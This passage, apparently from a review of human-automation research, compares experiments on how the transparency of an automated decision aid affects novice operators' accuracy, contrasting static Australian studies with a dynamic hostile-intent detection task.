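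The nuclear study's participants were unusual, because 12 of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the job. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The Australian studies are near the top of that range, but they also relied on novices. The papers acknowledge this and note that real operators face more complex missions.

Nothing on the Australian screen changes while the participant is deciding, and this may matter as much as the participants' inexperience. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an experiment in which the situation kept developing and transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance. People did better with the automated aid than without it, but worse than the aid would have done alone. In the 2024 Australian experiment, by contrast, people with the high-transparency display were right about 86 per cent of the time, although the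 agent was right only 75 per cent of the time. They could do the calculations themselves and had time to compare their answers with the agent's. An operator following a boat that keeps changing course may not be able to do either.
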